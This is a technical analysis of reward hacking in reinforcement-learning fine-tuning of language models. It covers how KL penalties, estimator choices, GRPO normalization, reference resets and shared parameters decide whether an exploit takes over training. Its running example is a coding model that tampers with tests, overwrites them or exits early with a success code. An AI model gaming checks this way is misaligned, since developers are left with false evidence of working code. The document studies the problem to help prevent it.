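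Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising the size of each reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes the tail heavy. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the training reward generally kept climbing while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Heavy tails may not be the whole explanation, because the eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256, which also makes the same β a much weaker penalty relative to the reward.

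They also trained a policy, under a KL penalty, to attack a reward model with token sequences that didn't have to be readable text. The rewards it earned had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This shows that optimization can find extreme scores in a learned reward model, but the theorem is about the tail under the reference model, before optimization.

If all rewards lie within a range of width R, then Z is finite, which rules out the catastrophic case, and an exploit can dominate only when β is at or below R/L. For bounded rewards, Mroueh also derives a limit on the gain that is proportional to √KL. For a reward between 0 and 1, this limit is √(KL/2) once the reward is centered on zero, so a policy within 0.02 nats of the reference model can gain at most 0.1. The reward must be bounded for each response. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that instead squashes the average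 reward into a fixed range. This limits how much the objective can gain from reward, so the best policies keep their divergence near zero and rely on rare, extreme responses.

Verifiable rewards of 0 or 1 are bounded, so catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur with them, but the ordinary threshold still applies.

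## Whether a KL penalty prevents takeover or delays it

The dominance threshold describes the optimal policy under the KL penalty, but training starts at the reference model and takes time to reach that policy. Takeover is the point in training when the exploit becomes more likely than honest behavior. Whether the penalty prevents takeover or only delays it depends on the penalty's strength and on whether the reference model stays fixed.

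### An equation for the exploit's log-odds

Suppose there are two responses, each with a fixed reward. Write p for the exploit's current probability and ℓ for its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which start at −L. Differentiating the penalized objective with respect to p gives

dJ/dp = Δ − β(ℓ + L)

The first term is the reward gained by moving probability to the exploit. The second is the extra penalty, which is β for every nat the log-odds have risen since the start.

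How quickly the log-odds respond to this slope depends on the algorithm. The simplest case is natural-gradient ascent, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of how much it changes the network's parameters. For two responses it gives

dℓ/dt = Δ − β(ℓ + L)

where t is the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. Without a penalty, the log-odds rise by Δ nats per unit of time and reach zero at t = L/Δ. With a penalty, the solution is

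ℓ(t) = −L + (Δ/β)(1 − exp(−βt))

The log-odds approach Δ/β − L, which is their value in the tilted optimum. They reach zero only if the threshold ratio x = βL/Δ is below 1, and then takeover comes at

t = −(1/β) ln(1 − x)

Dividing this by L/Δ gives the factor by which the penalty delays takeover, −ln(1 − x)/x.

| Threshold ratio x | Delay factor | Speed of the log-odds at takeover, relative to the start |
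|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 4.65 | 1% |
| 1 or more | no takeover | – |

In the running example (L = 4.6, Δ = 0.95), takeover happens at t = 4.8 without a penalty, at 6.6 with β = 0.1 and at 17.1 with β = 0.2. At β = 0.5, tampering levels off at 6.3% of responses, however long training continues.

The KL penalty hardly slows the exploit's early growth because it depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and at the start the policy hasn't moved. With x = 0.5, an exploit that starts at a probability of one in a million takes only 15% longer to reach one in a thousand than it would without the penalty, and most of the delay comes after that.

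Long delays are possible only very close to the threshold. To postpone takeover tenfold, x must be within 0.005% of 1, and nobody can estimate L precisely enough to choose such a β. So under this equation, a fixed penalty toward a fixed reference either prevents takeover or postpones it by a small multiple. At the commonly used β of 0.001, a one-in-a-million exploit with a reward advantage of 1 takes over less than 1% later than it would with no penalty.

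Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) show in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing average reward pushes the odds between responses further and further apart. They say that remedies such as stronger regularization only delay the collapse onto a few responses. Their proof, however, requires an objective that consists of average reward alone. With a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, the log-odds settle at a finite value. Their description does fit a penalty too weak to keep x above 1, as well as the moving references discussed below.

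The solution also shows that training time and penalty strength are interchangeable in this idealized setting. Without a penalty, the policy at time t is exactly the tilted optimum for a KL coefficient of 1/t. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves a similar correspondence for multi-step problems with an entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty toward a uniform policy. Stopping an unpenalized run early is therefore like applying a penalty, and substituting 1/t for β in the dominance threshold gives the takeover time t = L/Δ. With a penalty, the policy at time t is the tilted optimum for a coefficient of β/(1 − exp(−βt)), which falls toward β as training continues but never drops below it.

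### Ordinary gradients start much more slowly

Most training uses ordinary gradients. In a policy with one adjustable score (a logit) for each response, ordinary gradient ascent raises each logit at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage over the average reward. This follows from the theorem that Sinha and colleagues prove. With two responses and a penalty, the log-odds obey

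dℓ/dt = 2p(1 − p) × [Δ − β(ℓ + L)]

The new factor, 2p(1 − p), is tiny when the exploit is rare. Without a penalty, takeover comes at t = (L + sinh L)/Δ, where sinh L is about half the odds against the exploit under the reference model. This gives 57 units of time in the running example and about 500,000 for a one-in-a-million exploit with a reward advantage of 1, compared with 13.8 for the latter under natural gradients. The wait therefore grows with the odds against the exploit, not just with their logarithm.

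The factor multiplies the reward and the penalty equally, so it changes neither the final policy nor the condition x < 1. But it makes the penalty delay takeover even less. For nearly all of the wait, the exploit is still rare and the policy is close to the reference model, where the penalty has little effect. For the one-in-a-million exploit, the penalty lengthens the wait by only 4% at x = 0.5 and 8% at x = 0.9.

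Other responses can delay the exploit far more than this. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. In the coding example, these could be tampering, a nearly complete solution and a failed attempt. If their starting probabilities are 1%, 5% and 94%, training first moves toward the response with reward 0.9 and needs more than 7,000 updates to leave it for the one with reward 1.0. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy is close to optimal after 100 updates.

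In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) describe a mechanism they call self-trapping. Once one response dominates, any worse responses pull the average reward below its own, so its logit keeps rising at nearly full speed while the rare best response barely moves. Their modified gradient prevents self-trapping by giving less weight to rare, below-average responses. They prove a bound on the escape time that is proportional to the logarithm of the initial odds between the dominant response and the best one, divided by the initial probability of everything except the dominant response. If the only responses are an exploit and the dominant honest behavior, that probability is the exploit's own, so a very rare exploit still starts slowly.

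A response can get stuck at a low probability even if it was not rare at first. The main negative result in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) concerns a single prompt for which the starting model gives the best response at least one time in six. Ordinary gradient training makes that response exponentially rare even as the average reward rises, and the response needs exponentially many updates to recover. A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this. If the penalty is weak enough to permit a nearly optimal policy, it pulls the model back appreciably only after the best response has almost vanished.

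If the best-scoring response is an exploit, this slowness protects the developers, but only by accident. The slowness depends on which other responses compete with the exploit, and it would equally delay a correct solution that scored best.

These equations also assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples. *SimHack* (2026), from Google, defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack, which is close to takeover as defined here. Onset times differed greatly between training recipes that started from the same model, and they also varied between runs of the same recipe. Because the equations give only one answer for each set of inputs, they can at best describe a typical run.

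### Verifier errors and the direction of training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask the same question about programs that check responses and sometimes get them wrong. They analyze Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Their measure of the checker's quality is

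J = (share of correct responses it accepts) − (share of incorrect responses it accepts)

This J is unrelated to the objective J(π). With 0-or-1 rewards, J is the average reward of correct responses minus the average reward of incorrect ones, so incorrect responses have a reward advantage of −J.

Without a KL penalty, the sign of J determines the outcome. Incorrect responses die out if J is positive and take over completely if it is negative. If J is zero, their share does not change systematically. In this model, errors that leave J positive slow training without changing its final result, which the paper describes as "rate, not fate." The log-odds equation with β = 0 implies the same thing, because any reward advantage, however small, eventually leads to takeover.

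The model assumes that the checker's error rates stay constant during training, but they change when some incorrect responses always pass. Suppose again that the coding model tampers 1% of the time and that 5% of its honest attempts succeed. The checker accepts every correct response and only about 1% of incorrect ones, so J starts at a nearly perfect 0.99. But training removes the failed attempts and leaves the tampering. Eventually the checker accepts every incorrect response that remains, and J falls to zero. Under natural gradients with no penalty, tampering ends at the 17% calculated earlier instead of disappearing. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may drift during training, and say that their equation then gives only the direction of change at each moment.

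They also find that, among equally rewarded responses, GRPO's ordinary gradients favor the one that was most common at the start, until it crowds out the others. This could suppress tampering or promote it, depending on how varied the working solutions are. If nearly all of them take one form, at 4.95% of responses, that form would crowd out tampering. If they are spread evenly over a hundred different programs, overwriting the tests, at 0.8%, is more common than any one of them and would crowd them out. A KL penalty toward a fixed reference, however small, removes this effect from the final policy, because the tilted optimum preserves the reference model's odds between equally rewarded responses.

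Rad and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the reference model. It changes ℓ, the log-odds of incorrect responses, at the rate −β(ℓ − ℓ_ref), where ℓ_ref is the value of ℓ under the reference model. The share of incorrect responses then settles between 0% and 100% instead of going to one extreme. If J is negative, meaning the checker is misleading, the penalty limits the increase in incorrect responses, but they still end up more common than under the reference model at every β, and they approach 100% as β falls to zero.

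The position of their equilibrium is less reliable. Their equation multiplies the reward term by the extra factor of p(1 − p) that comes from ordinary gradients, but omits this factor from the penalty term. An algorithm that follows the gradient of the penalized objective multiplies both terms by the same factor, which cancels when they balance, so the equilibrium is the tilted optimum. In their version, the remaining share of correct responses shrinks only roughly in proportion to β, whereas in the tilted optimum it shrinks exponentially in 1/β.

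They also describe the equilibrium as unique, but this does not hold for rare exploits. Suppose J = −0.1, the reward standard deviation is 0.5, the learning rate is 1, each class has one kind of response, and the exploit has a reference probability of one in a million. At β = 0.002, their equation has equilibria at exploit shares of almost exactly one in a million, about 6% and about 91%. A run that starts at the reference model stays at the lowest share, so the penalty appears to prevent takeover. With both terms in the same form, the break-even β would be at least 0.007, and the exploit would take over at 0.002.

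They tested the sign of J but not the penalty, since they set β to 0. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped some test results. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, that share was about 12.8%.

| J | Correct responses rejected | Incorrect responses accepted | Problems solved after training |
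|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

This is good evidence that a small reward advantage can reverse the direction of training. At J = −0.1, incorrect responses passed only ten percentage points more often than correct ones, yet the model lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. The result is weaker evidence about rare exploits, because the large majority of answers were already incorrect before training and the checker's errors were random, which left no particular trick for the model to discover. The runs were also too short to show whether noisy checkers with a positive J eventually lead to the same accuracy as a perfect one.

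### References that move

A fixed KL penalty can prevent takeover because it pulls the policy toward the reference model more strongly as the policy moves away. Some training recipes remove this protection by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out the result when each round of training converges before the next reset. The first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β). The second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds

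π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β)

This is the tilted optimum for a coefficient of β/k, measured from the original reference model. The exploit's log-odds are kΔ/β − L, so it dominates once k is greater than x. In the running example at β = 0.5, where x is 2.4, tampering makes up 6% of responses after one round, 31% after two, 75% after three and 95% after four. The same penalty would prevent takeover if the reference stayed fixed, but here it only delays takeover until the third round.

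A round that stops before converging raises the log-odds less than a converged round does. Under natural gradients, a round of length T raises them by (Δ/β)(1 − exp(−βT)). This is slower than unpenalized training by a factor of βT/(1 − exp(−βT)), which is 1.6 when βT is 1 and 3.2 when it is 3. The factor approaches 1 as rounds get shorter, so the penalty has almost no effect when resets are very frequent.

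Each reset of the reference model also returns the logged KL divergence to zero, so it can stay small throughout a run in which the exploit goes from rare to dominant. If a reset comes after the exploit has spread, the new reference model already contains it, and the penalty discourages a return to honest behavior. With a fixed reference, developers can in principle reverse a takeover by raising β far enough, because the log-odds move back toward the new optimum.

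Developers still have good reasons to reset the reference, since Huang and colleagues prove that repeated resets can avoid the failure they found in ordinary gradient training. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to its reference in each round and makes the round easy to solve, yet the sequence of rounds still reaches the highest achievable reward. For policies built on fixed pretrained features, the number of samples and updates needed depends on how often the starting model produces a best-scoring response. The proof covers simplified versions of GRPO and of PPO, an older, widely used algorithm, as well as the method behind the Kimi models. But the highest achievable reward here means the highest training reward, so if only an exploit earns it, the theorem guarantees that training reaches the exploit.

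Ackermann and colleagues report that resets improved their models' true quality more than a weaker fixed penalty did. The formula for converged rounds can't explain this difference.

In the limiting case, the only penalty is toward the policy from the previous update, with coefficient b. Rad and colleagues show that the best next policy multiplies every current probability by exp(advantage/b) and normalizes. If the exploit starts with log-odds of −L and has a reward advantage of Δ, its log-odds after n updates are nΔ/b − L, so takeover comes after about bL/Δ updates. For a one-in-a-million exploit with a reward advantage of 1, that is 139 updates at b = 10 and 1,382 at b = 100. The coefficient acts as an inverse learning rate and does not affect the final policy. Rad and colleagues similarly conclude that clipping, which PPO and GRPO use to limit how much one update can gain from changing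 a response's probability, does not alter the average direction of training when updates are small.

Keeping the original reference but steadily lowering β to zero has the same effect. The pull toward the reference eventually becomes too weak to hold the log-odds at any fixed value, and the exploit takes over. With natural gradients and a schedule of β = c/t, the log-odds rise linearly and reach zero at (1 + c) × L/Δ. Compared with no penalty, a schedule of 1/t doubles the time to takeover, and 9/t makes it ten times as long. Ackermann and colleagues also consider a stepped schedule, with a coefficient of β/i in round i. If every round converges, this schedule gives the same sequence of policies as resetting the reference.

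*Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space* (2024) proves the corresponding result for a class of control problems with an entropy penalty. When the penalty's strength is fixed, training converges exponentially fast to the best penalized policy. When the strength decays at a suitable rate, training converges to the best unpenalized policy, with an error inversely proportional to training time if the actions are discrete. If β levels off above zero, the penalty still offers protection, and the lowest value of β determines whether the exploit eventually dominates.

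### KL budgets

Developers can cap the policy's KL divergence from the original reference model at K nats instead of penalizing divergence. The best policy under this cap is still a tilted one, but the coefficient is whatever value makes the divergence exactly K nats. A policy that always uses a rare exploit has a divergence of about L nats, or 13.8 for a one-in-a-million exploit. Takeover, where the policy exploits half the time, requires only about L/2 − 0.69 nats, or 6.2 in this case.

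| KL budget in nats | Largest share of an exploit with reference probability 1% | Largest share of a one-in-a-million exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 77% | 26% |
| 5 | 100% | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 76% |
| 15 | 100% | 100% |

The reward advantage does not appear in this calculation. With a penalty, a one-in-a-million exploit that earns only 0.01 more than honest behavior stays rare unless β is below 0.0007. With a budget, if the exploit is the only way to gain reward, the best policy uses the whole budget on it, whether the advantage is 0.01 or 1,000. On the other hand, the limit holds for any reward size, training algorithm, or run length. Developers need to know only how rare the exploit is, and if L is uncertain, they can use its lowest plausible value.

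A budget small enough to exclude exploits may also exclude useful learning. Raising the success rate on a problem from 5% to 95%, with no other change, takes 2.65 nats of KL divergence. That much divergence would also let a one-in-a-million exploit reach 23% of responses, or a one-in-a-hundred exploit reach about 70%. Changes in style or length use up the budget too, because by the chain rule any shift within the honest responses adds to the total. Ziegler and colleagues in effect used a soft budget when they adjusted β to keep the divergence near a target.

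Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee further. If the budget applies to the average divergence, a policy can stay close to the reference model on most prompts and diverge sharply on a few. With an average budget of 1 nat, a one-in-a-million exploit can take over completely on 7% of prompts, and these are likely to be the ones where exploiting increases reward the most.

A KL limit that applies separately to each update, as in trust-region methods, offers no lasting protection, because each new policy becomes the starting point for the next. It doesn't guarantee a long delay either. For example, suppose an exploit starts with a probability of one in a million and each update can move the policy by at most 0.01 nats. If every update uses the full limit to make the exploit more likely, its probability passes 50% on the twelfth update.

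## Where real training departs from the tilted optimum

The tilted optimum is the best policy when the reward is the raw score, the penalty is the true KL divergence from a fixed reference model, and the policy can take any form. Real training runs change several of these conditions at once. Most of the changes make it easier for an exploit to take over than the dominance threshold suggests. But training can reinforce an exploit only after sampling it, which makes takeover harder.

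### Small coefficients

The simplest departure is that many developers choose a very small β. The penalty keeps an exploit less likely than honest behavior only if the exploit's log-improbability L is greater than Δ/β, so each β implies a minimum L. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give 0.04 as the default β in TRL, Hugging Face's training library. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, used 0.005 in runs that generate responses and update the model in parallel. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, used a much larger value, 0.5, in controlled tests on math problems. The table adds values of β from earlier sections.

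| β | Where it appears | L needed when Δ = 1 | L needed when Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Liu and colleagues, math problems | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 10 | 1 |
| 0.04 | TRL default in early 2025 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 0.02 | Golechha and colleagues, strongest penalty | 50 | 5 |
| 0.005 | Shah and colleagues, parallel runs | 200 | 20 |
| 0.001 | GX-Chen and colleagues, "commonly used" | 1,000 | 100 |
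| 0 | Recipes without a penalty | no L is enough | no L is enough |

At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.1 offsets 100 nats of improbability, which is how improbable the exact 200-token tampering response was in the earlier example. A penalty this small therefore discourages very little of what a model could plausibly do.

Some training recipes drop the KL penalty altogether. Liu and colleagues report that the developers of DAPO, an algorithm for rule-based rewards, removed it to improve performance. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* reports the usual justification, that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. ProRL keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference model, so the penalty can only delay the point at which an exploit overtakes honest behavior.

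The table assumes an exact KL penalty and raw rewards. Training recipes based on GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt, usually use neither.

### Estimating the KL term

Computing the KL divergence exactly would mean summing over every possible response, so programs estimate it from the responses they sample. Write u for π_ref(y)/π(y), the reference probability of a sampled response divided by its current probability. Three estimators are common:

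k1 = −ln u

k2 = (ln u)² / 2

k3 = u − 1 − ln u

When the policy tampers half the time and the reference model tampers 1% of the time, k1 is 3.91 for tampering and −0.68 for honest attempts, while k3 is 2.93 and 0.30. Over the policy's samples, k1 and k3 both average to the exact divergence of 1.61 nats, but k2 averages 3.94. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

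Training follows the gradient of the penalty, however, and an accurate estimate of the penalty can have the wrong gradient. The gradient depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward as a fixed number or adds it to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) and differentiates it. Either way, the penalty pushes down the log-probability of each sampled response by β times a coefficient. The table gives the coefficients for the same policy.

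| Penalty | Coefficient | Tampering | Honest attempts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact KL, k1 in reward, or k2 in loss | ln(π/π_ref) | 3.91 | −0.68 | 4.60 |
| k1 in loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k3 in loss | 1 − π_ref/π | 0.98 | −0.98 | 1.96 |
| k3 in reward | k3 itself | 2.93 | 0.30 | 2.63 |

The difference in the last column pulls the policy back toward honest behavior. If a developer mistakenly puts k1 in the loss, there is no pull, because the reference model's probability is a constant and disappears on differentiation. The effective β is then zero, regardless of its configured value. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model this way at β = 0.5, the run was almost indistinguishable from one without a penalty.

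Putting k3 in the reward is worse than its table entry suggests. Once honest attempts have fallen to 1% of responses, the penalty is 93β for an honest attempt and 3.6β for tampering, so it makes the behavior it should protect even rarer. Shah and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on math problems at four values of β, and every run with k3 in the reward collapsed partly or completely.

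GRPO popularized putting k3 in the loss, and this setup trained stably in the same experiments. The k3 gradient coefficient is close to the exact one near the reference model, but when a response becomes much more likely than it was under that model, the exact coefficient keeps growing while k3's levels off at 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that k3 restrains the policy more weakly late in training. Vojnovic and Yun show that for a policy at equilibrium, the gradient of k3 is essentially that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference model's responses.

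This changes the threshold substantially. With two kinds of response, the policy stops changing when the reward advantage equals β times the difference between their coefficients. When a rare exploit reaches 50%, its coefficient is about 1 and that of honest behavior is about −1, however rare the exploit was initially. The break-even β is therefore about Δ/2 and does not depend on L. A one-in-a-million exploit with a reward advantage of 1 has a break-even β of 0.072 under the exact penalty and 0.5 under this one. The reversed divergence penalizes a policy for abandoning what the reference model does, but barely penalizes it for adding something the reference model hardly ever does.

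Programs usually apply k3 to each token separately. Shah and colleagues show that the gradient is then that of the reversed divergence at each token. The calculation above holds directly for an exploit that depends on one unlikely token. If the exploit needs several, each additional one uses up roughly β of the reward advantage, so the number of unlikely tokens matters more than how unlikely each one is.

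Shah and colleagues recommend k1 in the reward, the only one of the four combinations they tested that has an unbiased gradient. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss has the same expected gradient. Both results assume that the current policy generated the responses. If a slightly older policy did, all four combinations are biased, and loss penalties usually lack the standard correction. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with the Qwen model at β = 0.05, training with k1 in the reward gave average accuracy 6% higher (relative) than k3 in the loss on math tests, and 19% higher on physics, chemistry and biology questions. The experiments measured accuracy and stability, so they are only indirect evidence about exploits.

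Averaging over tokens can also weaken the penalty. The KL divergence of a response is a sum over its tokens. If the training code instead penalizes the average log-ratio per token and leaves the reward unchanged, it divides the penalty by the response's length. With 1,000-token responses, a nominal β of 0.1 acts like 0.0001. If the code averages the reward term over tokens too, the balance between reward and penalty within a response stays the same, but short responses get larger updates than long ones. That favors a 200-token exploit over a 1,000-token honest solution with the same reward.

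### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Vojnovic and Yun point out that this makes the result independent of the reward's scale, so doubling every reward changes nothing. If rewards are 0 or 1 and a fraction p of responses pass, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The gap between passing and failing, which was 1, becomes

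normalized gap = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, this raises a passing response's reward advantage over a failing one from 1 to at least 2. The advantage is 2 when half the responses pass and about 10 when 1% or 99% do. Because GRPO doesn't normalize the penalty, this has the same effect as cutting β by at least half. PPO-style recipes typically subtract the penalty from the reward before normalizing the total, as Liu and colleagues describe, so the balance between the two doesn't change. The variant Dr. GRPO subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it keeps the original reward advantage.

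Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the consequences for an idealized GRPO with an exact KL penalty. Each round finds the best policy for rewards normalized with the previous round's pass rate. The result is a tilt of the original reference model, with the normalized gap in place of the raw one:

log-odds of passing after round n = 1 / (β√(p(1 − p) + ε)) − log-odds against passing under the reference model

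Here p is the pass rate after round n − 1, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A fixed point is a pass rate that stays the same from one round to the next. Mroueh proves that it is always higher than the reference model's pass rate and that, under mild assumptions, training converges to it.

If only the exploit passes, the pass rate equals the exploit's share, so the last term is L. When that share is 50%, the normalized gap is 2, so the break-even β is 2/L, twice its usual value. Suppose tampering starts at 1%, no honest attempt passes, and β is 0.5. With raw rewards, tampering makes up 6.9% of the tilted optimum. With normalized rewards, a policy that moves in small steps settles at a fixed point of 38%. A policy that fully optimizes each round reaches nearly 100% tampering in the first round, because the normalized gap starts at 10. The gap is large again near 100%,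 so tampering stays dominant.

These figures assume that the algorithm knows the exact pass rate, but in real training it estimates the rate from a small group of responses. In a group of eight, the normalized gap is at most 3.0, which it reaches when one response passes. In a group of two, only which response scored higher matters, and the average gap is 1 when there are two possible answers.

Vojnovic and Yun analyze GRPO with both the normalized reward and the k3 penalty, and the policy they obtain is not an exponential tilt. For a question with two possible answers and large groups, they find that the better-rewarded answer has a minimum probability that depends only on β. Balancing the reward gradient against the penalty gradient gives a minimum of 1/(1 + β²), which is 99.8% at β = 0.04. The next table compares the four combinations of reward and penalty for a one-in-a-million exploit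 that earns 1 while everything else earns 0. The normalized columns assume large groups and small steps.

| β | Exact KL, raw reward | Exact KL, normalized reward | k3 in loss, raw reward | k3 in loss, normalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.0007% | 3.7% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | over 99.99% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.04 | 99.999% | over 99.99% | 96% | 99.8% |

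The break-even β rises from 0.072 in the first column to about 0.145, 0.5 and 1 in the others. A developer who used the original formula to choose a β of 0.1 for a GRPO run would expect the exploit to stay near 2%, but it would reach 99% at equilibrium. At very small β, however, k3 leaves slightly more honest behavior than the exact penalty, because it strongly raises the probability of responses that have nearly vanished.

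Normalization also magnifies small differences in reward. In the earlier example, a length penalty cut the reward of working solutions to 0.98 while tampering earned 1, and the break-even β was 0.0125. While many attempts fail, the standard deviation stays large. Once nearly every response passes, the only remaining variation is the 0.02 difference, which GRPO scales up to at least 2. With an exact KL penalty, a difference of 2 raises the break-even β to 1.25, a hundred times its earlier value.

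### Exploits that training never samples

When every response in a group earns the same reward, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. A hard problem therefore contributes no reward gradient until some response passes. If the first response to pass is an exploit, the update favors it strongly. In a group of eight, its normalized advantage is √7, or about 2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38.

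Exact gradients push on every response in proportion to its probability, but sampled gradients don't push directly on an exploit until the run samples it. Suppose a run uses 10,000 prompts, visits each ten times and samples eight responses per visit, for 800,000 responses in all. If an exploit has a probability of one in a million on every prompt and nothing else raises that probability, the chance of sampling it at least once is 55%. The chance falls to 0.16% if L is 20 nats, and to about one in 10¹⁶ if L is 50 nats.

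So a rare exploit's L must be less than Δ/β, or the penalty keeps it from overtaking honest behavior, and not much more than the logarithm of the number of responses sampled, or training is unlikely to find it. For a run that samples 800,000 responses, that logarithm is 13.6. With a reward advantage of 1 and an exact penalty, sampling is then the tighter limit whenever β is below about 0.07. At β = 0.001, the tilted optimum favors exploits with an L of up to 1,000 nats, but a run of this size would directly find only those up to about 14, plus a few rarer ones by chance.

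This limit protects developers without any effort on their part, but it is fragile. Taking a hundred times more samples raises it by 4.6 nats. It also applies to the exploit's current probability, which training can change before the exploit appears. If opening the test file helps honest attempts, training makes opening it more common, and tampering that begins the same way becomes more likely to be sampled.

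After an exploit takes over, the KL penalty does almost nothing to bring honest behavior back except when an honest attempt is sampled. Suppose honest attempts have fallen from 99% of responses to one in 10,000. With k3 in the loss, an honest attempt has a coefficient of about −9,900, so the penalty would push up its probability enormously, but only in the rare group that contains one. Liu and colleagues warn that such coefficients cause explosive updates and unstable training.

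### Parameters shared across prompts

The formulas treat each prompt separately, as if the model could change its behavior on one without affecting the others. In a real network, every prompt's gradient changes the same weights. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues isolate the effect of these shared weights in a setting small enough to compute every probability exactly.

Their task is to multiply two digits from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts. The answer is one of 100 two-digit strings, and the policy is a two-layer transformer with about 100,000 parameters. On each prompt, the checker accepts the right answer and exactly one wrong answer. The researchers vary how many prompts share the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64. They measure the hack fraction, the probability that an accepted response is wrong, averaged over prompts. It starts at 0.128, and since the right and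 wrong answers earn equal rewards, it would stay there in the tilted optimum at any β.

| | Hack fraction | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.128 | 44% |
| After training, each wrong answer accepted on one prompt | 0.025 | 97% |
| After training, same wrong answer accepted on all prompts | 0.160 | 84% |

Training on a prompt where a wrong answer is accepted also raises that answer's probability on other prompts, and training on a prompt where it is rejected lowers it. The size of each effect depends on how likely the model is to give the answer on the prompt being trained. If the answer is accepted on only one of the 64 prompts, the other 63 lower its probability, but if it is accepted on all 64, none do. Li and colleagues derive an approximate rule that these effects across prompts raise a wrong answer's probability when the weighted share of that probability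 on prompts where it is accepted exceeds the overall pass rate. Since the pass rate rises during training, an exploit can spread early and shrink later.

Training a separate copy of the transformer for each prompt removed the effect of how many prompts shared the wrong answer. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every prompt, the copies ended with a hack fraction 0.090 below the starting value and kept 96% accuracy. This is strong evidence that the effect comes from sharing parameters across prompts.

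The increase to 0.160 is less secure than the decrease to 0.025. The ten runs behind it ended anywhere from 0.02 to 0.56, and their median, 0.11, was below the starting value. The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step:

| Learning rate | Change in hack fraction, accepted on one prompt | Change, accepted on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
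| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The universal wrong answer does better than the one accepted on a single prompt at every learning rate in the table, but whether either becomes more common depends on the learning rate. With sampled GRPO in groups of eight, the hack fraction changed by −0.103 at one end of the table and +0.663 at the other. The objective is the same at every learning rate, so no formula based on the objective alone could predict these differences.

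A KL penalty pulls the mix of accepted answers back toward the reference model's, which can help or hurt. When one prompt accepted each wrong answer, raising β to 0.3 canceled the decrease in the hack fraction and cut accuracy from 98% to 82%.

How far an exploit spreads in a coding model should depend on how many problems it works on. Overwriting the tests or exiting early with a success code works on nearly every problem, so sharing should help these exploits spread, even to prompts on which the model has never tried them. Hard-coding the expected outputs of one problem's tests earns nothing on other problems, so training on those problems should make it less common. Li and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why some earlier studies found that training amplifies exploits and others found that it only preserves them, but they have not tested the idea on a full-size language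 model. Their experiments used a tiny network that they had taught the wrong answers in advance.

They also compared two repairs that an error count would rate as equal, since each stopped a checker from accepting the same number of wrong answers. One removed a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every prompt, and the other removed wrong answers that were each accepted on only one prompt. The model ended with 99% accuracy under the first repair and 91% under the second. At the next higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

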